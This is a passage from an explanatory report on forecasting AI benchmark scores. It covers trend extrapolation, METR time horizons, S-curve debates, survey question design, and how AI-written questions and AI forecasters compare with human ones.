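| Describing progress in terms people can picture | METR's 50% or 80% time horizon | The intervals are wide, and the tasks are tidier than real work |
| Following the pretraining of one company's models | Perplexity | It misses gains from reinforcement learning, and outsiders depend on the company for figures |
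| Estimating how much work AI takes over inside a company | Success rates on the company's real tasks | Staff change which tasks they hand over |

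## Producing a forecast from past results

Most forecasts of benchmark results begin with a trend. The forecaster collects comparable past results, puts them on a suitable scale, fits a line or curve and reads off its value at the deadline. A backtest, which uses the earlier results to predict the later ones, shows roughly how wide the forecast's interval should be. The forecaster then adjusts for factors the trend leaves out, such as the chance that nobody will publish a score.

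### Fitting and testing a trend

Past results are comparable when they come from the same version of a benchmark, with similar scaffolds and the same number of attempts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and got about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. A history that began with the first score and ended with the second would show a gain of about 29 points, although the model was the same. For a question about the best published score, the history should also include only scores that were records when published.

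The choice of scale matters most near the floor and the ceiling. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post about GPT-5 put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 75%, up from about 64% in April. Adding the same number of points each month gives 88% at the end of the year, and more than 100% from May 2026. In log-odds, the score rose from 0.58 to 1.10, and continuing at that monthly rate gives 1.71, or 85%, at the end of the year. The actual figure was 80.9%, so both forecasts were too high, but the one in log-odds was closer and could never have passed 100%.

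Time horizons aren't capped at 100% and have grown exponentially, so forecasters usually fit a straight line to their logarithm. Lee lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These allow two crude backtests, each using a line through two models' estimates to predict a later model's.

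| Models used | Doubling time | Model to predict | Forecast | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and o1 | 6.3 months | GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 3 hours |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 5.3 months | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 hours | 12 hours |

Both forecasts were for six to eight months ahead, and both were too low by a factor of nearly two. An interval for a forecast that far ahead should extend at least a factor of two on each side. Because both forecasts were too low, the trend was probably getting steeper, which is a reason to give recent models more weight. The quirk that Fithian found in METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes doesn't explain the steepening, because the best models were already past that range by the end of 2024.

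Backtests can also make a method look more accurate than it is, because they may use data that was revised after the forecast date. METR revised its older estimates in 2026, so someone predicting GPT-5's time horizon in mid-2025 would have had different numbers.

### Predicting general ability first

A one-step method predicts the score directly from a model's release date or training compute. A two-step method first predicts general ability, for example with a capability index, and then converts that ability into a score.

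Suppose the best model on the bookkeeping benchmark has an index score of 168 and solves 40% of the tasks, while an older model with an index score of 158 solves 26%. In log-odds, those results are −0.41 and −1.05, so each index point adds about 0.064. If the best index score rises by 14 points over the next year, the log-odds reach 0.49, which means solving 62% of the tasks. The forecast would be 53% for a rise of 8 points and 71% for a rise of 20.

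Forecasters can estimate the trend in general ability from dozens of benchmarks and many models, so they know it much better than the trend on one new test. They only need enough scores from the bookkeeping benchmark to estimate how success on it depends on general ability. But this method misses progress specific to bookkeeping, and an error in either estimate affects the forecast.

The idea comes from observational scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or training compute. Researchers normally find one by training a series of models, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 models that other people had already trained. This was difficult because two companies can use the same amount of compute and get models of very different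 quality.

Ruan and colleagues extracted a few underlying abilities from models' benchmark scores. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but ability translates into a score on a given task in the same way for all of them, so models from different companies can share one curve. The researchers found that several abilities thought to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-curve, which they could predict from small models. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

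However, GPT-4 already had scores on those simpler tests. A model due in a year has none, so the forecaster must also predict its ability, using release dates.

### Six methods and three forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods by backtesting. They used two possible inputs, training compute and release date, and three ways of getting from the input to a score. One went directly to the score. Another went through a general ability factor calculated from other benchmarks, and the last went through Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. (In an Elo system, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes.)

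The method that predicts Elo from release date, and then the score from Elo, came second in the backtests. Pimpale and colleagues chose it for their real forecasts because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, while almost every leading public model has an Elo rating. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtests are weak evidence about which method works best for long forecasts.

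They then predicted scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. They assumed their own simple scaffold for the low forecasts and the best published scaffolds for the high ones. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of a strong human solution.

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Best result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
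| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | above 1 |

The high forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The Cybench result comes from Anthropic, which ran 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39. The RE-Bench comparison is less exact, because METR had put little effort into getting the best performance from the models it tested, while the later record came from a more generous setup. To check the low forecasts properly, someone would have to run the new models in the same simple scaffold.

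The most likely reason the two forecasts were low is one Pimpale and colleagues had warned about: they fitted almost all their curves to models released before the spread of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They also noted that few people had tried to improve scaffolds for Cybench, which left more room for easy gains than on SWE-bench Verified.

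Their date forecasts did better, partly because the intervals were so wide. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The record passed 90% between the end of 2025 and September 2026, when it stood at 97%. Based on only eight models, they expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score about a year before the median date, close to the early end of the interval.

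All these intervals extend further toward later dates than toward earlier ones. If a benchmark score has 20 points left to gain and rises 20 points a year, it will take one year. Doubling the rate saves six months, but halving it adds a year. A forecaster who gives a date should therefore normally leave more room on the late side.

### What the trend leaves out

Pimpale and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, allowing the same model to appear more than once, fitted the curve to each sample and measured how much the forecasts varied. Bootstrapping captures the uncertainty that comes from having few models, but it assumes that the curve has the right shape and that future models will resemble past ones. Backtest errors include some of the error that arises when those assumptions fail, so they are a better guide to the width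 of the interval if the backtest covers a similar length of time to the forecast.

Release dates need a separate adjustment, because a trend line is smooth while models come out weeks or months apart. In the bookkeeping example, if the newest model at the deadline matches the trend of three months earlier, the forecast falls from 62% to about 57%. A trend fitted to past records already includes the usual delay, but the forecaster can still adjust for specific information, such as a developer's announcement that its next model will come out in January.

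The forecaster also has to consider who will publish the result. If there is a 15% chance that nobody will test any model released after mid-2027, the forecast should put 15% of its probability near a score of about 51%, the score expected for mid-2027.

Faulty tasks affect forecasts more as scores rise. If 10% of the bookkeeping tasks have wrong answer keys, the highest possible score is 90%. Refitting the curve with that limit lowers the one-year forecast only from 62% to 61%, but it lowers the three-year forecast from 91% to 84%.

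The hardest thing to judge is how much effort developers are putting into a benchmark. The 29-point gap between scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much effort can add when the model stays the same. A company that started training its models on bookkeeping could raise the score a lot without moving the capability index. One warning sign would be companies quoting the benchmark when they announce new models. But if companies have been working on a benchmark for years, the trend already includes much of this gain, so adding it would count it twice.

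With a median of 62%, these allowances might justify an 80% interval from 50% to 78%. The interval extends further above the median than below it because a published record can rise with extra effort but normally can't fall.

### Forecasting the longest time horizon of 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted the longest 50% time horizon that anybody would report by the end of the year. The record was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. That left about 13 months of growth:

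time horizon at the end of 2026 = 4 h 49 min × 2^(13 / doubling time in months)

With a doubling time of 7 months, the record doubles 1.86 times, growing by a factor of 3.6 to about 17 hours. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it grows by a factor of 13 to about 63 hours. The forecast therefore depends mostly on which past period's growth rate the forecaster expects to continue. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025.

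| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 17 hours |
| 185 days | ryan_greenblatt's figure for 2024 | 21 hours |
| 135 days | ryan_greenblatt's figure for early 2025 | 37 hours |
| 3.5 months | Close to METR's original estimate for the period since 2024 | 63 hours |
| 89 days | METR's revised estimate for the period since 2024 | 104 hours |

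In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recounts starting from the long-run trend of slightly fewer than two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Her median implies a doubling time of 5.6 months, and the two percentiles imply 7.9 and 4.3 months. She therefore gave most of the weight to the slower trend. Equal weight on doubling times of 7 months (17 hours) and 3.5 months (63 hours) would have given a median of about 33 hours, the geometric mean of the two forecasts.

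Her range was also narrow given how uncertain the starting point was. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later figure for Claude Opus 4.5 on the revised tasks as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Even if we knew that the time horizon would double every 7 months, that interval would spread the forecast from 10 to 38 hours.

Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR published revised estimates that put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Extrapolating at that rate gives 39 hours, almost exactly her 80th percentile. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarized the new pace as tenfold growth per year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable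 share of their compute.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, with an estimate of 12 hours. Cotra did not take such a noisy number literally, but she was impressed that the model had solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least once. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. A doubling time of 89 days implies a similar figure.

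Cotra also doubted that time horizons would stay meaningful at such lengths. Several people can usefully divide up a month-long project, but not an hour of debugging. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any length by dividing them up, and its time horizon would rise far above the trend. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it did work, forecasters could not predict the jump by extending a line fitted to shorter tasks.

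Faisal reports a time horizon of a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra in November. If that means roughly 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess. The comparison is rough because the year isn't over and METR estimated the length of many of the new tasks. On this evidence, her original median was too low and she overcorrected in March. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth per year, so the slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons* had not begun by November.

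The choice of period matters even more for longer forecasts. The October 2025 post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extended the recent four-month doubling trend, an exercise it called irresponsible, and reached month-long tasks (167 hours) by the end of 2027. If the time horizon instead doubled every seven months, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, it would reach 167 hours in late 2028.

### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

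No quantity can keep doubling forever, so a forecaster might prefer an S-curve to an exponential. An S-curve is easy to fit to percentage scores, because the ceiling is known to be 100%, or somewhat less if some tasks are faulty. A time horizon has no known ceiling, and forecasters can't work one out from early data.

An S-curve of the usual logistic form can be written as:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

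Here L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and m is the midpoint, the time when h reaches half of L. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(−km) × e^(kt). The ceiling and the midpoint affect this exponential only through L × e^(−km), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give almost the same early curve.

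The table shows three curves that start at 3 minutes and at first double every six months.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 200 hours | Ceiling of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| 1 | 12 min | 12 min | 12 min |
| 2 | 48 min | 48 min | 46 min |
| 3 | 3 h 12 min | 3 h 9 min | 2 h 46 min |
| 4 | 12 h 48 min | 12 h 2 min | 7 h 48 min |
| 5 | 51 h | 41 h | 14 h |

After two years, the lowest and highest curves differ by 2 minutes, far less than the error in METR's measurements. Three years later they differ by a factor of more than three. Fitting software will still give a best-fitting ceiling, but small errors in the latest few results can change it enormously.

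Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon, had found that an S-curve would not start to level off until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that growth had already peaked on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

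That comparison favors the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve to the time horizons themselves and judged both fits by their errors on that scale, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms. The last few models dominate the total error on that scale, because a miss of five minutes counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-2, whose time horizon was a few seconds.

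Later results are a better test. A logistic curve is steepest at half its maximum height, and the fitted curve is steepest around June 2025. The best time horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes shortly before then (o3) and 1 hour 50 minutes shortly after (Grok 4), so the curve should level off between three and four hours. METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by about half, and a similar correction would put the ceiling at six hours at most. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, well above that ceiling.

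Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one levels off, because each new technology takes over as the previous one slows. In their fit, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original figure gives about 7 hours for that July. Actual progress was already well above both curves by May 2026, and the best models were still improving quickly that November.

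These forecasts of a plateau have therefore failed so far, but the argument behind them is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues said that exponential growth would end without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. If growth continues, a defender can always call whatever caused it a breakthrough. They also presented their model as a plausible alternative and did not claim to have ruled out continued exponential growth. They were right that a good fit to past data could not show whether that growth would continue.

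### A jump or a steeper trend

A sudden recent improvement may be a one-time gain or the start of a faster trend, and forecasters often can't tell which from only a few later results.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from August to October 2026, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

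The trend inferred from past results depends partly on which models are included. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, public models alone were compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged trend, but the unreleased models made that explanation untenable. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit quite well.

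METR's steeper line rises by 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year, and dprkay's version rises by about 25. The jump is already in the latest scores, so it adds nothing to next year's gain. A forecaster who believes in a jump alone should add 15 points over the coming year, one who follows dprkay should add 25, and one who follows METR should add 29. The evidence doesn't rule out any rate between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old one, so averaging over several possibilities is safer than picking the line that looks best.

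### When a benchmark is saturated or new

The trend in past scores is little help once a benchmark is saturated. Whether the best model scores 97% or 98% may depend on a few faulty tasks, and neither score shows how well the model would do on harder work. Forecasters usually switch to a harder test and use a capability index to relate scores on the two tests.

A new benchmark has no past results, but testers can often produce some by running older models that are still available. Even two or three scores are enough for a two-step forecast like the one for bookkeeping, as long as some are well above zero.

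When every model scores zero, the forecast has to be very wide. A model that fails all 200 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. Suppose the new benchmark has the same slope as FrontierMath, 0.17 per index point, and the index rises by 14 points a year. A model family that starts at 1.5% would reach 50% in about 21 months, but one that starts at 0.1% would need nearly three years. A score of zero is consistent with both starting rates, and partial credit or an easier version of the same tasks would help tell them apart.

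*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a way to get more information from old benchmarks. When a model solves a task, the test produces a transcript of its reasoning, messages and tool use. Two models may both get the right answer, one directly and the other after many mistakes, and that difference may show which would do better on harder tasks.

The researchers used past models to simulate saturation. They called a task saturated if the three best models from one half-year all solved it. They then took transcripts in which models released in the next half-year had solved saturated tasks, and used only these to try to predict each new model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

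The best method had an AI judge compare two transcripts at a time. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, about 5.3 times lower than a baseline using only the saturated scores. Since these errors are squared, the typical error was about 2.3 times lower. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using simple features such as their length, did not do significantly better than the baseline.

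The baseline was easy to beat, though, because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models and so never predicted any progress. A forecaster would at least have continued the trend, and the 5.3-fold improvement doesn't show how much transcripts add to a forecast that does this.

The method also depends on access to a model's reasoning, which developers of closed models often don't release. Hiding the reasoning made the squared error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. The AI judge failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests on mathematics and science, which covered each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026. It underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025 because it had learned to judge ability from models that worked differently.

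Even when it works, the method only estimates the ability of an existing model. A forecaster can use that estimate as the latest point on the trend when scores no longer provide one, but still has to predict how much better the next model will be.

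## Making forecast questions quicker to answer

A careful forecast of a benchmark score can take hours. That is fine for an accounting firm with one decision to make, but not for a survey that needs answers from hundreds of people on several benchmarks. AI Digest's survey of 2025 forecasts had 421 participants. Epoch AI counts 380 answers to the question about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but 317 to each of the last two questions. Participants could add an 80% interval to their answers, but only 149 of the 380 gave a valid one for RE-Bench.

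Much of the work of answering a forecast question is the same for everyone. If 380 people each spend ten minutes looking up a benchmark's past scores, together they spend 63 hours on something the organizer could do once in an afternoon.

### Where the time goes

| What the answerer has to do | How the organizer can shorten it |
|---|---|
| Read the criteria | Ask the question in one sentence and put the full rules below it |
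| Find the best score and earlier records | Supply a short table and a chart, with dates and sources |
| Work out the highest possible score | State it next to the question |
| Turn an opinion into a distribution | Ask for three numbers instead of a whole curve |
| Enter the answer | Use the same layout every time, and let people skip questions |

The one-sentence version should include the condition most likely to change the answer. For the bookkeeping benchmark, this might be the rule that only models on sale count. The judge still needs the full rules, and so does anyone who thinks the outcome will depend on a detail.

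A well-chosen unit also saves time. One of Sempere's questions asks how much computation the largest training run will use, and a note suggests estimating how many times the current record will double. This unit also works for METR's time horizon, because most people find "three more doublings" easier to judge than a number of hours.

Forecasters can answer with three numbers, the median and the two ends of an 80% interval. Typing them takes seconds, while drawing a curve on Metaculus means adjusting its shape until it looks right. Software can also catch simple mistakes, such as a median outside the interval.

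Doctors had similar problems when researchers needed thousands of probabilities from them for a statistical model of esophageal cancer. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes what went wrong with several formats. One used lotteries, in which an expert compares a bet on the event with a bet at known odds, and the odds change until the two seem equally good. This took far too long. Marking a line from 0 to 1 was less work, but the doctors disliked having only three labeled points and struggled with the mathematical notation in the questions. When they put several marks on the same line, they also seemed to space them to look neat. Forecasters who set an interval with sliders might likewise make it symmetrical, even when the score is close to its ceiling and could fall further below the median than above it. Number boxes probably make this less tempting.

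Reusing a question template saves reading time because people learn the rules only once. A survey could ask "What will be the best score on this benchmark at the end of 2027?" ten times, changing only the benchmark and its data. But one strong new model could raise all ten scores, so ten good forecasts would be weaker evidence of skill than ten on unrelated subjects. A template also hides quirks of individual benchmarks, such as the four separate leaderboards of OSWorld, a test of computer use.

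Letting people skip questions keeps them from guessing just to reach the next page, but those who answer may not be typical. For example, the 149 people who gave valid intervals for RE-Bench may have thought harder about the question than the other 231, so their intervals may not show how sure the whole group was.

### Sharing definitions between questions

Definitions are slow to write, so Parallel, the project behind the catalogue of faulty questions, wanted to reuse them. It guessed that a thorough study of AI progress might involve 1,400 to 42,000 uncertain claims. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, had covered about 500 questions in four years.

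Parallel's *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was meant to reduce the work each extra question takes. Writers use a term as the dictionary defines it and add a tag with the dictionary's version number. If somebody later improves the definition, old questions keep the old meaning, so the rules don't change for people who have already answered. A caret (^) after a word marks that the writer is using it differently from the dictionary.

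If a definition takes five hours to get right and 50 questions use it, that is six minutes of work per question. Answerers save less time at first, because they have to look up unfamiliar terms in the dictionary, but they save time when the same terms appear again.

A shared definition may also fit a question badly. The dictionary calls a job automatable if a machine can outperform a typical employee with up to six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the employee's cost. For a bookkeeper who costs $30 an hour, the machine could cost $300,000 an hour. That definition might suit a question about what is technically possible, but the accounting firm could not use it. The dictionary also needs a maintainer, and its latest release, version 0.3.0, dates from 2019. The organizer of a benchmark survey can get most of the benefit by defining "best score", "on sale" and "one attempt" once at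 the top of the survey.

### Deciding how much work a question deserves

Some questions should not go to a crowd. Sempere's list, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, sorts its most important questions by the kind of work they need, with some under more than one heading.

| Kind of work | Example from the list |
|---|---|
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few guessed quantities) | How much the world will spend on training AI in an average year from 2024 to 2040, compared with 2023 |
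| Research project | What fraction of labor AI will automate by 2040 |
| Forecasting tournament | How much computing speed per dollar Nvidia's best chip will offer in 2025 |
| Forecast by a hired group, because the question may be impossible to settle | How long after AI can automate 65% of labor an equally capable free model will appear |
| Data gathering | When at least 15% of new US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI |

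Sempere admits that the line between a tournament question and one that is too hard to settle is fairly arbitrary. A "resolution council", a panel that gives its best estimate when no source has the answer, would let tournaments include some questions that are otherwise too hard to settle.

The organizer should look up the current record on the bookkeeping benchmark before asking anyone for a forecast, because that is data gathering. Predicting next year's record suits a tournament or a quick survey. Working out what a score of 70% would mean for bookkeepers' jobs requires a research project, and two-minute answers would mostly be guesses.

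### When supplied numbers mislead

People save time by trusting the numbers an organizer supplies, so one mistake in them can affect every answer. AI Digest's survey gave $4.7 billion as the combined annualized revenue (the current rate projected over a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But the OpenAI figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. Someone who expected revenue to triple in 2025 would have forecast $14.1 billion from the supplied figure and $19.2 billion from the newer one. The result was $30.4 billion, so the old baseline explains only part of the error.

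The reference score for SWE-bench Verified changed while people were answering. It started at 55%, and the organizers updated it several weeks later, after OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3. Some participants' explanations still started from 55%. If two people both expected AI to halve its failures in a year, the one who started from 55% would forecast about 78% and the one who started from 71.7% would forecast about 86%. They would seem to disagree about the speed of progress when they had only seen different numbers. The survey's rules also excluded the newer score, because o3 had used several attempts.

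On FrontierMath, the starting score came from OpenAI's tests, but the survey used Epoch AI's results to settle the question. OpenAI put o3 at about 25%, while Epoch AI's highest score for it was 18.7%, so a forecaster who started from OpenAI's figure began about six points too high.

For RE-Bench, the survey gave people the relevant facts but didn't calculate the maximum average score. Each of the seven tasks has an estimated maximum, and Epoch AI calculated that these average 1.82. Some people forecast a higher score, perhaps because they doubted the maximums, but Epoch AI suspects they never considered them. The final result covered only five of the seven tasks, so the average maximum could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which five. Even a carefully stated maximum can therefore become wrong if the test changes.

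An organizer can prevent most of these problems by giving each number a date and a source, checking that it follows the question's rules, and recording which version each person saw. The form should warn anyone who enters a forecast above the stated maximum but still accept the forecast, because the maximum is an estimate.

Supplying a trend forecast as well would save the most time, but it could also pull everyone toward the same answer. If the bookkeeping question displayed "62% if the trend continues", the organizer could no longer tell whether 200 people who answered near 62% had judged independently or followed the displayed figure. The organizer can still collect independent answers by asking for one before showing the trend, and then allowing a revision.

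### How wording and format change the answer

Shortening a question can change the answer even if its meaning stays the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI experts about future milestones, sometimes fixing a probability, such as 50%, and asking for the year, and sometimes fixing a number of years and asking for the probability. The two forms are equivalent, but the experts did not treat them as equivalent, and research on forecasting gave no clear guidance about which is more accurate.

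A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), again assigned respondents to one of the two forms at random, and found that wording had a much larger effect. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Repeating a benchmark survey with identical wording every year therefore matters more than finding the perfect wording, because a change in the answers might otherwise come from a change in the question.

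The Forecasting Research Institute published an even more extreme example in 2023. When it asked for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the chance as "1 in X" and listed the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the format and how much from the examples.

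By contrast, people reading probabilities generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more worrying than one of "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Both findings can be true, because one is about how people react to a number they are given and the other is about which number they come up with. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% because smaller percentages look odd, but could easily write a tiny probability as "1 in X". Percentages work well for most benchmark questions, which have answers between 5% and 95%. For remote possibilities, an organizer could show both formats, so that a person who types 1% also sees "1 in 100" and can correct it.

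A short question can also produce a number that means something different from what the organizer wants. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panel would say in 2030 that each description fit best. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also have answered 23%. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording in its report.

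Critics also objected to having only three descriptions, because even the slow one had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that adding more would lengthen the survey and make the answers worse. That is a fair reason to keep the list short, but respondents who expected less progress than the slow description had no way to say so.

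### Questions written by AI

AI can do some of the organizer's work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions and later finds the answers. Earlier systems mostly used recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which tend to produce similar or trivial questions.

The new system began with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. For each one, an AI agent searched the web and suggested up to seven rough questions. Another agent added definitions, a deadline, a source and a summary of the current situation. Further agents graded each question on whether it was worth asking, whether it was unambiguous and whether an AI could settle it later. The system kept only questions with the top grade on all three and then removed duplicates, which left 1,499 of 14,073 questions, about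 one in nine.

Months later, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. The 131 questions they disagreed on went to a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. To check the results, a human expert settled 100 of the questions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been cancelled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system settles 4.9% of questions wrongly, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of its questions need cancelling, about half the rate on Metaculus, although the interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%.

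Other experts rated 149 of the questions and were less impressed. They accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and considered 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Settling all 1,499 questions by hand would have taken about 325 hours, at an average of 13 minutes each even with AI help. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says running so many agents for each question is expensive, but far cheaper than forecasting the questions at an expert level. It doesn't give a cost in dollars.

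Benchmark questions may be harder for such a system. The question set covered 12 topics, but not AI benchmarks. Bosse and colleagues found that agents had trouble with long PDF documents and with web pages that load data only after a click, and many leaderboards and developers' reports are in these formats. Agents also struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened, which they would have to do if no model had reached 70%.

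The agents' instructions would also need changing. They favor questions with a probability between 30% and 70% and allow an agent to move a threshold to get there. That makes a tournament more interesting, but the accounting firm's 70% threshold can't be moved. For now, it makes sense for an agent to draft the rules and collect past scores, and for a person to check both.

### AI forecasts as first drafts

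AI can also draft the answer. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. FutureSearch lists a set of 116 numerical AI forecasts for $9, about 8 cents each. At that price, every question in a survey could come with a draft forecast, and people would only have to correct it.

People disagree about whether the drafts are good enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting, combines questions generated from data series with questions from prediction sites. On the questions from prediction sites, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters'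 median forecast. The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024 and that its statistical adjustment for newer questions becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It also objected that some of the questions from prediction sites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly require looking up data. Finally, it suspected AI systems of copying market prices, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had been shown.

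Luck is another possible explanation, since the test covers many AI systems and some will do well by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who made this point before the July result. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives an example from the test's preliminary ranking, where four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026 but only one remained above them in April.

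Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but an outside analysis supports its concern about copying. Dominus (2026) found that by 11 August, 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the market price they were given, and none had reliably done better. The superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came closest. Repeating the price would therefore have matched the best forecasters on these questions, but a new question about a little-known benchmark usually has no market price to copy.

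Metaculus runs live contests in which the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. As Wilson reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in spring 2026 by an average of 1.25 points per question, over 99 questions. If the professionals gave 60% to what happened, a team 1.25 points behind gave it about 59%. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 60% against 49%. The spring lead was small enough to be luck, but professionals took nine of the top ten individual places.

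The contest has become even closer since then. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth.

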